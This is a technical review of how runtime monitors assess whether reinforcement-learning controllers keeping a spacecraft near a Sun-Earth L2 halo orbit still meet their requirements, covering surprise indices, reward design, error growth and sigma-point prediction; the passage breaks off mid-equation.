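# Runtime competence monitoring of reinforcement-learning controllers in spacecraft orbit tracking

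## What a runtime competence monitor checks

A runtime competence monitor checks whether an automated controller, while operating, still does its job to the standard its users need. Here, the controller is a neural network that keeps a spacecraft near a required orbit. It is trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and error, usually in simulation. The monitor is separate software that runs alongside the controller. It compares incoming measurements with a probabilistic model of what they should be if the task is going as required, and raises an alarm when they are too improbable under that model.

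Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder have studied this pairing for spacecraft near L2, a point about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth on the side away from the Sun. In a frame that rotates with the Sun and Earth, their gravity balances the centrifugal force at L2, and a spacecraft can circle the point on a three-dimensional periodic path called a halo orbit. These orbits are unstable, so a small error in position or speed grows until the spacecraft drifts away. Operators therefore make small, repeated corrections, called stationkeeping manoeuvres, to keep the spacecraft near a reference trajectory, which is the required position and velocity over time. In *Designing Sun-Earth L2 Halo Orbit Stationkeeping Maneuvers via Reinforcement Learning*, Bonasera, Bosanac and colleagues (2022) trained a network to plan these corrections for a scenario based on an earlier design of the Nancy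 Grace Roman space telescope.

### The control loop

The spacecraft's true state consists of three numbers for position and three for velocity, none of which is known exactly. Sensors measure this state with some noise. The policy, the trained function that maps an observation to a control action, turns the measurement into a manoeuvre, in this case a near-instant change of velocity. The thrusters carry out the manoeuvre with some error. Gravity, the pressure of sunlight and smaller disturbances then move the spacecraft to a new state, and the next measurement starts the cycle again. *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making* (Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) simulates fifteen such cycles per revolution. A revolution lasts roughly six months, so the spacecraft makes about one manoeuvre every twelve days.

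Errors can enter at every point in the control loop, and they all combine in the next measurement. A monitor can therefore use measurements to detect errors from almost any source, but it can seldom use them to identify the source.

### What training leaves unknown

Reinforcement learning needs a score. At each step of a simulated flight the training software computes a reward $r_t$, a number that might be high when the spacecraft stays close to its reference and uses little propellant. Training seeks the policy with the highest expected total,

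$$V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The network itself consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. After every batch of simulated experience an algorithm shifts the weights a little towards actions that scored better than expected. Bonasera and colleagues began in the circular restricted three-body problem (CR3BP), a simplified model in which the Sun and the Earth move in circles and the spacecraft has negligible mass, and moved on to a fuller model with the Moon and sunlight pressure. In one simulated flight of 10.33 years the finished policy kept the spacecraft mostly within 100 km and 0.05 m/s of its reference, with manoeuvres that added up to 2.285 m/s. A conventional optimisation method gives comparable results.

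An operator cannot judge how well a policy is currently performing from its weights or its training reward. The weights are fixed after training. They determine which action follows from each observation, but contain no information about a thruster that began to underperform yesterday. The training reward records performance in simulated flights. Ratheesh and colleagues accept that it can show whether a policy is well trained, but point out that it may not reflect problems during execution, such as a thruster misfire.

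A spacecraft could keep computing the reward in flight, but only from noisy measurements, because the true state is available only in simulation. Reward curves can also be misleading in simulation. *OrbitZoo* (2025) trained agents to match another satellite's orbit, and in one experiment the reward stayed constant because the agent had run out of fuel and was coasting. A policy that held its orbit perfectly would also produce a flat curve, but at a different level.

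### Competence and four questions about it

Competence is how well one can expect the controller to meet stated task requirements under present conditions. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) defines it similarly, in terms of an agent (the algorithms, models and data), its context, its outcomes and a "competency standard", a benchmark that comes from outside the agent. Sensors and thrusters belong to the context, so competence can fall even when the software doesn't change. Competence also depends on the standard. A policy that keeps a telescope within 100 km of its reference is competent if the mission requires it to stay within 150 km, but not if the limit is 10 km.

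Usage varies. For Valiente and Pilly (2024), in *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, competence is the predicted likelihood that an agent completes its task, which they contrast with the usual aim of maximising reward. *EqC* (2026), a work on robot learning, tests "competence awareness" as failure detection: an alarm should come during runs that fail and stay silent during runs that succeed. With so much packed into one word, it is easy to run together four questions that need different evidence:

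- Is the spacecraft on the required path? An estimate of its state and the reference trajectory are enough to answer this.
- Does the model of the dynamics fit? This takes a comparison of each measurement with what the model predicts from earlier ones, given the manoeuvres since.
- Is the spacecraft about to cross a safety limit? This concerns a boundary and the next stretch of flight, and it is the province of run time assurance, an online mechanism that alters or replaces commands to keep such limits.
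- Will the task succeed? Only a forecast to the end of the mission, propellant included, can answer this.

The answers to these questions can differ, as in this invented case. A mission must stay within 100 km of its reference for ten years, with enough propellant for 3 m/s of velocity change in all. The spacecraft's surface reflects more sunlight than the dynamics model assumes, so between manoeuvres it always drifts more than predicted. The policy corrects the extra drift every time, but this takes 0.5 m/s a year, compared with about 0.22 in Bonasera and colleagues' long simulation. The spacecraft is on its path and no safety limit is near, but the dynamics model does not fit and the task will fail because the propellant runs out after six years.

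The pattern reverses when the policy is at fault. Gravity and sunlight may act exactly as modelled while the policy receives a measurement unlike any in its training and commands a bad manoeuvre. The spacecraft then leaves its path, but the dynamics model still fits because, given that manoeuvre, it predicts the departure correctly.

*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) describes an algorithm that assesses model fit and task success separately. A simulated delivery robot compares each observation with its model's prediction, which takes little computation. If an observation is surprising enough, the robot runs a more computationally demanding simulation of the rest of the task to re-estimate its chance of success. When obstacles changed during the run, robots with this trigger made more deliveries over 100 attempts than robots that assessed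 themselves only at the start. The two did equally well when nothing changed. In a second experiment, some of the surprises occurred because obstacles had vanished, which made the task easier. An alarm about poor model fit was therefore a reason to re-estimate the chance of success, which could have risen or fallen.

### The self-confidence framework

The surprise index, which expresses how improbable a set of measurements is under a model, came to this spacecraft work from a broader programme at Boulder. Matthew Aitken proposed "machine self-confidence" in his 2014 master's thesis. According to the survey *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (2017), he meant a machine's own assessment of its ability to carry out tasks, given uncertainty about the world, its own state, its reasoning and its execution. He suggested a scale from −1 (no confidence) to 1 (complete confidence),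 with 0 for total uncertainty.

In *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) compare the self-confidence score they aim for to the error estimate from a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that combines predictions and measurements into an estimate and also outputs the estimate's likely error. Engineers can trust that error figure once they have tuned the filter correctly and validated it against simulations and real sensor data, and a self-confidence score should be trustworthy on the same terms. In earlier schemes, experts assigned confidence values by hand for each scenario. The Boulder framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), computes them from quantities that decision-making software already produces. It has five factors, and the right-hand column below applies each to orbit tracking.

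| Factor (earlier name) | What it assesses | Orbit-tracking version |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent (command interpretation) | Whether the formal task matches what the user wants | Do the reward and the reference trajectory express the mission's real requirement? |
| Model and data validity (model validity) | Whether the models are good enough stand-ins for reality | Do measurements look as the dynamics and sensor models predict? |
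| Solver quality | Whether the approximations behind the decisions are adequate | Does the network do about as well as a trusted optimiser? |
| Expected outcome assessment (outcome assessment) | Whether the range of likely results is acceptable | In how many simulated futures does the spacecraft meet its limits? |
| Historical performance and experience (past performance) | What earlier tasks suggest about this one | How did past manoeuvres, or similar spacecraft, fare? |

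By 2022, only two of the five factors, outcome assessment and solver quality, had worked-out methods. Outcome assessment weighs how far predicted rewards exceed a minimum acceptable value against how far they fall short of it. Solver quality compares the method in use with a slower, trusted one. Israelsen and Ahmed report a study in which 255 online participants decided whether to dispatch a simulated delivery truck. Participants who received reports on one or both of these factors scored better.

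Ratheesh and colleagues propose the surprise index as a measure of model validity only, and Israelsen and colleagues list it under the same factor, alongside other measures of fit. In the framework, outcome assessment and solver quality both depend on model validity. A poor fit therefore casts doubt on any forecast of success, but a good fit does not establish that the policy is good or that the task is feasible.

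The spacecraft study also broadens the factor. Its policy learned without a dynamics model, so it contains no model to validate. Ratheesh and colleagues instead compare measurements with an external model of how the spacecraft should move if it follows its reference. A low index can therefore result from a bad manoeuvre, wrong dynamics or a wrong sensor model. In one of their test cases, the simulated spacecraft followed the reference exactly, but the index still fell to zero when the sensor was noisier than the model assumed.

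### Assumption-alignment tracking

In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues start from the premise that every decision-making algorithm rests on assumptions, and write a small checker for each one they can identify. In one study, a simulated robot had to reach its charger within a time limit. Its checkers covered camera noise, whether the robot moved straight when commanded to, and whether the rest of the world stayed still, among many others. Because designers will overlook some assumptions, they also add "progress checkers", such as distance covered so far, as a catch-all.

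The checkers then feed a forecast of the total time,

$$\hat{C} = t + \bar{C}\,\eta,$$

where $t$ is the time elapsed, $\bar{C}$ is the time the rest should take if every assumption holds, and $\eta$ is a correction drawn from past runs with similar checker readings. Say 100 seconds have passed and the planner expects 50 more. Among the most similar past runs, those with 70% of the weight took 1.5 times the planned remainder and those with 30% took three times. The forecasts are 175 and 250 seconds, so against a limit of 220 seconds the predicted chance of success is 70%.

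A spacecraft version might compare the velocity change a thruster delivered with the one commanded, and track propellant use as a measure of progress. This would help diagnose failures because a failing checker points to a particular assumption, while an overall surprise statistic gives only one number. However, the method needs a lot of data, and the correction $\eta$ has to come from runs in which assumptions failed. For a spacecraft, most of those runs would have to be simulated. The method as Cao and colleagues present it also forecasts the completion of tasks with a defined end, which stationkeeping lacks.

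Israelsen and colleagues object that a sophisticated system can rest on a huge number of assumptions, that designers cannot know in advance which will matter, and that a broken assumption need not cause failure. The progress checkers partly address the first two objections. The learned correction addresses the third fairly well, because it estimates how much harm past violations have done. Cao and colleagues in turn criticize FaMSeC for lacking a systematic way to assess and combine all its factors. This criticism is fair, since Israelsen and colleagues themselves describe the combined score as largely notional.

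### Gaussian, covariance and chi-square

A monitor needs a probability distribution to flag a measurement as improbable. This is usually a Gaussian, or bell curve. For a single quantity, the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ define the curve. The standard deviation measures spread, and its square is the variance. About 68% of values lie within one $\sigma$ of the mean and about 95% within two.

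Several quantities may vary together, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records this: variances on the diagonal, and off the diagonal the covariances, which are positive when two quantities tend to be high or low at the same time. Take two readings, a day apart, of the spacecraft's offset from its reference along one axis. Each has mean 0 and a standard deviation of 10 km. An offset on the first day mostly persists to the second, so the two are strongly correlated, with a coefficient of 0.8:

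$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 80 \\ 80 & 100 \end{pmatrix}\ \text{km}^2.$$

The squared distance of a set of readings $y$ from its mean, scaled by the covariance, is

$$\epsilon = (y-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (y-\mu).$$

If both readings are +10 km, $\epsilon$ is about 1.1. If one is +10 km and the other −10 km, $\epsilon$ is 10, because a 20 km jump in a day is unusual even though each reading alone is only one standard deviation from the mean.

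If the Gaussian model is right, $\epsilon$ follows a chi-square distribution, which can be used to convert it into a probability. This is the distribution of the sum of the squares of $k$ independent Gaussian quantities, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Here $k$, the number of degrees of freedom, is the number of measured values. The distribution has mean $k$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2k}$. For $k = 2$, the chance of a value larger than $\epsilon$ is $e^{-\epsilon/2}$, which is 57% for the pair on the same side and 0.7% for the pair on opposite sides. Ratheesh and colleagues stack up to a hundred readings of six numbers each. A hundred readings give 600 degrees of freedom, so $\epsilon$ should be near 600, give or take about 35.

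These percentages are only as accurate as $\Sigma$. If every entry in the matrix is halved, $\epsilon$ doubles for the same readings. The harmless pair then drops from 57% to 33%, and the suspicious pair from 0.7% to less than 0.005%.

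## Turning the required orbit into a testable requirement

A monitor can check whether a spacecraft stays near its halo orbit only if the requirement specifies how near, for how long, and how nearness is measured. The stationkeeping task that Bonasera and colleagues gave their policy specifies most of these details for the Sun-Earth L2 case.

### The stationkeeping task

The reference trajectory takes about 180 days per revolution. In the CR3BP, it is a periodic halo orbit. The fuller ephemeris model uses the actual motions of the Sun, Earth and Moon and has no exact periodic orbits, so the reference there is a continuous 21-year path computed to keep the shape of the halo.

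The only disturbances in the simulation are momentum unloads, in which thrusters fire to slow the spinning wheels that hold the spacecraft's orientation. The wheels gradually speed up as they absorb outside torques, and slowing them also changes the spacecraft's velocity, in the simulation by 8.7 mm/s in a random direction. Each 21.67-day cycle starts with a stationkeeping manoeuvre, followed by three unloads at 130-hour intervals, and the next manoeuvre comes 130 hours after the last unload. Even without any instability, the three unloads would typically carry the spacecraft about 15 km off its path by the end of a cycle.

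In these simulations, the policy receives the exact position and velocity, and the thrusters perform every manoeuvre perfectly. The later tests, which apply the surprise index to a related policy, add sensor noise. The policy is a small network with three hidden layers of 16 units each. Its inputs are the reference state, the deviation from it, the date and the number of manoeuvres left in the episode.

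A training episode has eight manoeuvres over 173 days, about one revolution. It starts from a random error of up to roughly 475 km along each axis and contains no unloads. Five million training steps in the CR3BP took 37 minutes, and another five million in the ephemeris model took 36 hours. Training in the ephemeris model alone took 73 hours and ended with almost the same reward.

The mission goal was to stay close enough to the reference for at least ten years using less than 5 m/s of velocity change per year. For the 10.33-year test flight, the researchers switched the unloads on and reset the count of remaining manoeuvres each time, so the policy planned each of its 175 manoeuvres as if it were the first of a new, undisturbed episode. The policy used 2.285 m/s in total, close to the 2.22 m/s that constrained optimisation needed over about ten years for a similar spacecraft in an earlier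 study. The flight began more than 100 km from the reference, and after the first half-year the deviation at the end of a cycle rarely exceeded 100 km or 0.05 m/s.

This is a good result, but it comes from a single trajectory. In a conference version of the work, *Designing Impulsive Station-Keeping Maneuvers Near a Sun-Earth L2 Halo Orbit* (Bonasera, Elliott and colleagues), an earlier policy used 5.13 m/s over 8.84 years and kept the spacecraft within 211 km. That policy also meets the propellant goal comfortably, so the goal alone does not distinguish the two policies.

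### What the reward measures

The reward for each step depends on $d$, the distance from the reference at the end of the 21.67-day arc, and on $u$, the manoeuvre in units of about 0.14 m/s:

$$
r = \begin{cases}
-B\ln \delta_1 + K(1-\lVert u\rVert) & \text{if } d \le \delta_1\\
-\ln d + K(1-\lVert u\rVert) & \text{if } \delta_1 < d \le \delta_2\\
-100 & \text{if } d > \delta_2
\end{cases}
$$

Distances are fractions of the Sun-Earth distance, so $\delta_1 = 6.68\times10^{-7}$ is 100 km and $\delta_2 = 1.67\times10^{-5}$ is 2,499 km. The constant $K = 15$ sets the weight of propellant relative to position, and $B \approx 1.05$ gives a small bonus for being inside the 100 km band. The episode ends beyond 2,499 km. The position part of the reward is as follows.

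| Distance at the end of the arc | Points for position |
|---|---|
| 1 km | 14.91 |
| 99 km | 14.91 |
| 101 km | 14.21 |
| 200 km | 13.53 |
| 1,000 km | 11.92 |
| 2,499 km | 11.00 |
| More than 2,499 km | −100 in all, and the episode ends |

The logarithm is useful for training because it gives the policy some incentive to move closer from any distance, but it penalizes large errors only lightly. A spacecraft that ended all eight arcs 1,000 km from its reference, ten times the allowed distance, would still earn 90% of the maximum total of 239.3 points, before any deduction for propellant use.

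The reward also trades position against propellant. Each extra millimetre per second of manoeuvre lowers it by about 0.11 points, so the step at the edge of the band equals the penalty for only 6.5 mm/s, half an average manoeuvre in the ten-year flight. An episode that violates the 100 km limit can therefore score higher than one that does not, as two invented episodes show when their rewards are added up without discounting. A spacecraft that ends every arc inside the band and uses 0.13 m/s scores 225.4, while one that ends three arcs at 200 km but uses only 0.08 m/s scores 226.6.

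In simulations, again without unloads, Bonasera and colleagues compared the policy with a constrained optimiser from 500 random starting points. The optimiser had to end every arc within 100 km, and it did. The policy used about 10% more propellant and its average deviation was only slightly larger (77 km against 70 km), but it exceeded 100 km at least once in 21.2% of its runs. The researchers attribute the difference to the limit being a constraint for the optimiser but only a term in a sum for the policy. They also report a 100% success rate in a separate test of 100 runs, but that test counted a run as a success if it stayed within 2,499 km.

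A high total reward therefore shows that the policy balances distance and propellant in roughly the proportions its designers chose, but only for one revolution at a time and without the unloads that occur in flight. The position terms also do not measure velocity or anything that happens between the ends of arcs. A separate test is needed to show that the policy meets a requirement.

### How fast an error grows

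How long a spacecraft can safely spend outside its band depends on how unstable the orbit is. *Geometrical Analysis of Station-Keeping Strategies About Libration Point Orbits*, by Farrés, Gao and colleagues, reports that errors on a typical halo orbit grow by a factor of about 1,500 per revolution. An uncontrolled spacecraft near a Sun-Earth halo orbit leaves the neighbourhood in less than 180 days, even if the initial error is very small.

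The growth happens along one direction. Near a halo orbit one can re-express the six components of a deviation along six special directions called Floquet modes. A deviation along the unstable mode grows exponentially, and one along the stable mode shrinks at the same rate. The other four modes neither grow nor shrink exponentially. For an error $e_0$ along the unstable mode and a period of 180 days,

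$$e(t) = e_0 \times 1500^{\,t/180},$$

with $t$ in days. Over one manoeuvre cycle the factor is $1500^{21.67/180} \approx 2.4$. An uncorrected error of 100 km becomes 241 km after one cycle, 582 km after two and about 1,400 km after three. It reaches the 2,499 km cut-off after

$$t = 180 \times \frac{\ln(2499/100)}{\ln 1500} \approx 79 \text{ days},$$

which is between the third and fourth missed manoeuvres. These are averages over a revolution. The actual rate varies along the orbit, and the formula becomes less accurate as the spacecraft moves further from the reference.

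By the same formula, an unstable error of 1 km takes 113 days to reach 100 km. If the policy stopped correcting altogether, the spacecraft could therefore still pass a 100 km test for several months, though unloads would shorten that time. When it failed the test, 79 days would remain before the cut-off.

Farrés and colleagues also explain why stationkeeping can take so little delta-v. A manoeuvre generally only has to cancel the unstable component, not return the spacecraft to the reference, and the spacecraft then keeps circling the libration point. The unloads in the ten-year flight add up to about 4.5 m/s. The policy used half that, probably because much of each random nudge falls along directions that need no correction.

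### Writing the requirement

A usable requirement settles five things. The values on the right are one possible version for the running case, built from the numbers above.

| Item | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | The largest acceptable deviation, and in which quantities | 100 km in position |
| Clock | The reference point for the deviation, and when to check it | Same instant, at the end of each 21.67-day cycle |
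| Time allowed outside | How long an excursion may last | Never two checks in a row, after a first half-year to settle |
| Fuel budget | The total velocity change, and over what period | 5 m/s in any year |
| Horizon | How long all this must hold | Ten years |

We cannot tell from the published summary whether even the ten-year flight met this version of the requirement. Excursions were rare after the first six months, but two in a row would be a failure, and the summary does not show whether any were consecutive.

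A tolerance on distance treats all directions alike. Two spacecraft can both be 100 km from the reference, one displaced along the unstable mode and the other along the stable mode. After one cycle without a manoeuvre, the first is 241 km away and the second about 41 km. A mission that only needs to remain near L2 could limit the unstable component and allow larger deviations in other directions. A telescope that must be in a known place for tracking or communications may still need a distance limit. Adding a velocity limit gives earlier warning, because a spacecraft on its reference with a velocity error of 0.05 m/s will drift about 94 km by the next manoeuvre, not counting the effect of the instability.

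Some missions have no reference trajectory. Farrés and colleagues describe how operators of the solar observatories ACE and Wind choose each manoeuvre so that one velocity component will be zero when the spacecraft crosses a given plane a revolution or two later. Planners have considered similar strategies for the James Webb and Roman telescopes. The requirement for such a mission would concern that crossing, so a monitor that checks whether the spacecraft stays within a 100 km tube would not test it.

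The deviation can be the distance to where the spacecraft should be now, $\lVert r(t)-r_{\text{ref}}(t)\rVert$, or the distance to the nearest point of the path, $\min_s \lVert r(t)-r_{\text{ref}}(s)\rVert$. Farrés and colleagues find little practical difference between the two and use the same-instant distance because it is trivial to compute. That is reasonable for planning manoeuvres, but the choice matters more in a pass-or-fail test. If the spacecraft follows its path at 250 m/s but runs ten minutes late, its nearest-point deviation is zero and its same-instant deviation is 150 km. This delay lies along one of the neutral modes, so a controller that cancels only the unstable component will not remove it. The delay may matter if the mission has timed its orbit to avoid eclipses. Otherwise, using the same-instant distance produces alarms about a harmless delay.

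Checks at the end of each cycle match the reward and the published results, but they miss an excursion that begins and ends between manoeuvres.

**Time allowed outside.** If the requirement allows no time outside the band, one unlucky series of unloads counts as a failure. A long allowance can use up the time needed for a rescue. An unstable 100 km error grows to 241 km after one cycle outside the band, which is well within the range of starting errors in training. After three cycles, the error exceeds every starting error the policy trained on, and only about 14 days, or two-thirds of a cycle, remain before the cut-off.

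The fuel goal of 5 m/s per year is more than twenty times what the policy used, so a monitor that checked only this figure would raise no alarm even if consumption rose twentyfold. Fuel budgets vary widely between missions. ISEE-3, the first spacecraft at a libration point, made manoeuvres averaging 2 m/s about every three months, while European Space Agency studies for the solar observatory SOHO found that 0.5 m/s per year was possible. The accounting period also matters, because under a single ten-year limit of 50 m/s, a thruster fault could waste propellant for years before consumption exceeded the limit.

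A small chance of failure per revolution adds up over a mission. If each revolution carried an independent 21.2% chance of leaving the band, the chance of completing twenty revolutions without an excursion would be 0.788^20, or less than 1%. The true figure for the policy will be different, since those 500 runs began with random errors that a settled spacecraft would not have, and they included no unloads. But a test over one revolution is weak evidence about a ten-year requirement unless someone also shows how the risk accumulates across revolutions.

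### Learned guidance in 2025 and 2026

Learned guidance has since moved to harder problems, mostly near the Moon. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Station Keeping on Near Rectilinear Halo Orbits*, Suda, Shimane and colleagues (2023) trained a stationkeeping policy for the type of elongated lunar orbit planned for the Gateway space station. In repeated simulations with full ephemeris dynamics, the policy's propellant use rose almost linearly from one revolution to the next and varied little between runs.

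The strongest recent results are for reaching a halo orbit. In *Neural Costate Guidance for Autonomous Cislunar Low-Thrust Trajectory Generation*, Graebner and Beeson (2026) trained a network on solved examples, rather than by trial and error, to predict costates, which are auxiliary quantities from optimal control theory that determine the best thrust. The simulated spacecraft flies from a high Earth orbit to a halo orbit around the Earth-Moon L1 or L2 point, with navigation errors and thruster outages. In the most severe L1 cases, 94% of spacecraft reached the target when a numerical correction refined the network's predictions, compared with 72% and 51% for two conventional controllers that tracked a fixed reference. Solving the whole optimisation problem again on board would have taken about 60 times as much computation.

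On the route to a strongly unstable L2 halo orbit, the learned method still beat the alternatives in the harder cases, but its success rates were lower overall. Small early prediction errors can grow until the spacecraft reaches states unlike those in the training data, where the network's predictions are unreliable. Graebner and Beeson name this as the main problem for future work. It is also a good argument for a monitor, since a 94% success rate over many flights can't be used to tell whether a particular flight is among the 6% that fail.

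Fereoli, Schaub and Di Lizia, in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Proximity Operations Guidance and Control in Cislunar Space*, also warn that ordinary feedforward networks, the kind Bonasera and colleagues used, often extrapolate poorly, and that the guidance can become unstable outside the training conditions. Their own policy, for a spacecraft approaching another near a lunar halo orbit, has an internal memory that lets it adapt during flight. Reinforcement learning may still have an advantage under random disturbances. Holt, Origer and Izzo (2025), in *Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks*, compared reinforcement learning with imitation of optimal trajectories on two interplanetary transfers and two landings on small bodies. The networks trained by imitation reproduced the optimal solutions more closely, while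 those trained by reinforcement learning adapted better when conditions varied at random.

The rewards still have the structure that caused trouble above. In *Reference trajectory-aided reinforcement learning for autonomous exterior cislunar transfers*, Campana and Topputo (2025) add a fuel penalty to terms for closeness to the target and to the reference trajectory, but they define success separately, as arriving within set tolerances of the target position and velocity. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Massively Parallel Simulation for Low-Thrust Multi-Revolution Rendezvous* (2026) also penalises both fuel and distance at each step.

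None of these works repeats the ten-year test near Sun-Earth L2. *LeLaR* (2025) reports the first in-orbit demonstration of a satellite attitude controller trained by reinforcement learning, on the nanosatellite InnoCube. The controller learned entirely in simulation and performed robustly in repeated manoeuvres, but its task was to point the satellite, which does not involve the slow exponential drift of a halo orbit.

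Conventional control can also handle the requirement. In *Robust Halo Orbit Stationkeeping Under Missed Thrust Events and Maneuver Execution Errors*, Shrivastava and Oguri (2026) build the path limits into the controller's design, so it cannot break them to save propellant. They model thruster outages as random switches between operating modes and manoeuvre errors as bounded noise that scales with the size of the manoeuvre. Within that model, the spacecraft stays within its path limits with probability one. In nonlinear simulations of a lunar and a Saturnian halo orbit, it also recovered from repeated outages. The asteroid mission Dawn had more than fifteen unplanned thruster outages. Flight teams still rely mostly on rules of thumb, safety margins and extensive simulation on the ground. Shrivastava and Oguri criticise these methods for offering no formal guarantee.

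## Predicting what the measurements should be

The expectation model is the distribution of the measurements that should arrive if the flight goes as required. It assigns probabilities to measurements, which a limit such as "within 100 km at the end of each cycle" does not do. If the distribution is Gaussian, the designer has to supply a mean for every measurement and a covariance for every pair.

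### A linear system, step by step

In a linear system, each new state is a matrix times the old state, plus some additions. Ratheesh and colleagues start from the standard form

$$x_{k+1} = F_k x_k + G_k u_k + \Gamma_k w_k, \qquad y_k = H_k x_k + v_k.$$

The state $x_k$ contains the position and velocity at step $k$, $u_k$ is the manoeuvre, and $y_k$ is the measurement. The state transition matrix $F_k$ advances the state by one step, and $G_k$ converts a manoeuvre into a change of state. Process noise $w_k$, with covariance $Q_k$, is a random disturbance representing forces and errors the model leaves out. The matrix $\Gamma_k$ determines which parts of the state this noise affects. The matrix $H_k$ selects what the sensor measures, and $v_k$ is sensor noise with covariance $R_k$. In the spacecraft test the sensor measures all six components of the state, so $H_k$ is the identity matrix.

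A one-dimensional example shows what each ingredient does. It follows the spacecraft's offset along the unstable direction through one 21.67-day manoeuvre cycle, during which an error in that direction grows by a factor of about 2.4. The other values are invented, although one of them, 15 km, is roughly the drift that three momentum unloads cause.

| Ingredient | Value | Mean afterwards (km) | Standard deviation afterwards (km) |
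|---|---|---|---|
| Initial uncertainty | 10 km | 0 | 10 |
| State transition | × 2.4 | 0 | 24 |
| Known manoeuvre | −24 km by the end of the cycle | −24 | 24 |
| Process noise | 15 km | −24 | 28.3 |
| Measurement noise | 5 km | −24 | 28.7 |

The manoeuvre moves the mean but does not widen the spread, because the monitor receives the command and treats it as exactly known. The variances of independent errors add, so standard deviations of 24 km and 15 km combine to $\sqrt{24^2+15^2} = 28.3$ km.

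With more dimensions the same steps become

$$\mu_{k+1} = F_k\mu_k + G_k u_k, \qquad P_{k+1} = F_k P_k F_k^T + \Gamma_k Q_k \Gamma_k^T,$$

where $\mu_k$ and $P_k$ are the mean and covariance of the state. The predicted measurement has mean $H_k\mu_k$ and covariance $H_kP_kH_k^T + R_k$. Anyone who takes the formula for the mean from Ratheesh and colleagues should check its control term. As printed, it repeats the latest manoeuvre in every term of a sum in which each manoeuvre should appear once.

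### Why one measurement bears on another

The mean and covariance at each separate time do not yet describe the whole sequence. Ratheesh and colleagues first try their method on a stationary platform with a GPS-like sensor, and a one-dimensional version of that set-up shows what is missing. Suppose the platform's position has a standard deviation of 10 km and the sensor noise has one of 1 km. Each reading then has a variance of 101 km². Both readings contain the same unknown position, so they also share a covariance of 100 km²:

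$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 101 & 100 \\ 100 & 101 \end{pmatrix}\ \text{km}^2.$$

The chance of getting a less probable pair is 61% for two readings of +10 km, but only 0.15% for readings of +10 km and +5 km. If the covariances are set to zero, these figures become 37% and 54%, so the second pair, which is faulty, looks more normal than the first, which is good.

For a moving spacecraft the shared part changes between measurements. The covariance between a measurement at step $i$ and a later one at step $j$ is

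$$\Sigma_{ji} = H_j\,\Phi_{ji}\,P_i\,H_i^T,$$

where $\Phi_{ji}$ is the product of all the transition matrices from $i$ to $j$. In the example from the table, the covariance between the measurements at the start and end of the cycle is $2.4 \times 100 = 240$ km².

Together, the means, variances and covariances give the joint distribution of the whole sequence. It contains a prediction of each measurement given the ones before it. For two measurements, the conditional mean and variance are

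$$\mu_{1|0} = \mu_1 + \frac{\Sigma_{10}}{\Sigma_{00}}(y_0-\mu_0), \qquad \Sigma_{1|0} = \Sigma_{11} - \frac{\Sigma_{10}^2}{\Sigma_{00}}.$$

If the sensor reads +10 km at the start of the cycle, the prediction for the end changes from −24 km (standard deviation 28.7 km) to −4.8 km (standard deviation 19.1 km). A Kalman filter does the same calculation when it updates its estimate (Gustafsson and Hendeby, *Unscented Kalman Filter*). Deisenroth (2011) shows that the common Gaussian filters differ only in how they approximate the joint distributions used in this calculation.

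### Sigma points for nonlinear dynamics

Motion near a halo orbit is not linear, so no single matrix correctly predicts how every error will evolve. Ratheesh and colleagues use the sigma-point method from *A New Method for the Nonlinear Transformation of Means and Covariances* (Julier, Uhlmann and Durrant-Whyte, 2000). They reject linearization, which replaces the dynamics with their slope along the reference, because it predicts the uncertainty poorly. The sigma-point method is based on the observation that a probability distribution is easier to approximate than an arbitrary nonlinear function.

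The method replaces the initial distribution with a few carefully placed states. For a state with $n$ components, these are

$$\chi_0 = \mu, \qquad \chi_{\pm i} = \mu \pm \sqrt{n+\kappa}\; s_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,n,$$

where $s_i$ is the $i$-th column of a square root of the covariance matrix and $\kappa$ is a number the designer chooses. The central point has weight $\kappa/(n+\kappa)$ and each of the others has weight $1/(2(n+\kappa))$. A six-dimensional state needs thirteen points, one at the mean and a pair for each dimension. The computer runs every point through the full nonlinear dynamics, and the weighted mean and covariance of the results are the prediction.

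Sigma points help when a spacecraft may be ahead of or behind its expected place on a curved path. If the path has radius $r$, an error of $s$ along it puts the spacecraft about $s^2/(2r)$ to the inner side of the tangent line, whether it is early or late. Linearization predicts no sideways offset. With $n=1$ and $\kappa=2$, the sigma point at zero has weight 2/3, and those at $\pm\sqrt{3}\,\sigma$ have weight 1/6 each, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $s$. Their weighted average offset is $\sigma^2/(2r)$, the exact mean under this quadratic approximation.

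Julier and colleagues compared a linearized filter with a sigma-point filter for radar tracking of a body falling through the atmosphere. Across 50 simulated runs, the linearized filter's errors drifted outside its own two-standard-deviation bounds after about 30 seconds, while the sigma-point filter's errors stayed within its bounds. A monitor that used the linearized filter's covariance would have raised false alarms, because that covariance was too small for the filter's ordinary errors.

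For Gaussian uncertainty, Julier and colleagues recommend choosing $\kappa$ so that $n+\kappa=3$, but with six dimensions this makes $\kappa=-3$ and gives the central point a weight of −1. They warn that a negative $\kappa$ can produce an invalid covariance matrix, one with a negative variance in some direction, and offer a modified formula that avoids this. Another option is $\kappa=0$, which places the outer points about 2.4 standard deviations from the mean and gives them equal weights.

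The covariances between times come almost free. Each sigma point starts a trajectory, and the computer stores where that trajectory is at every measurement time. Ratheesh and colleagues then calculate

$$\Sigma_{x_i,x_j} = \sum_{n=0}^{12} \alpha_n\,(\chi_{n,i}-\mu_i)(\chi_{n,j}-\mu_j)^T,$$

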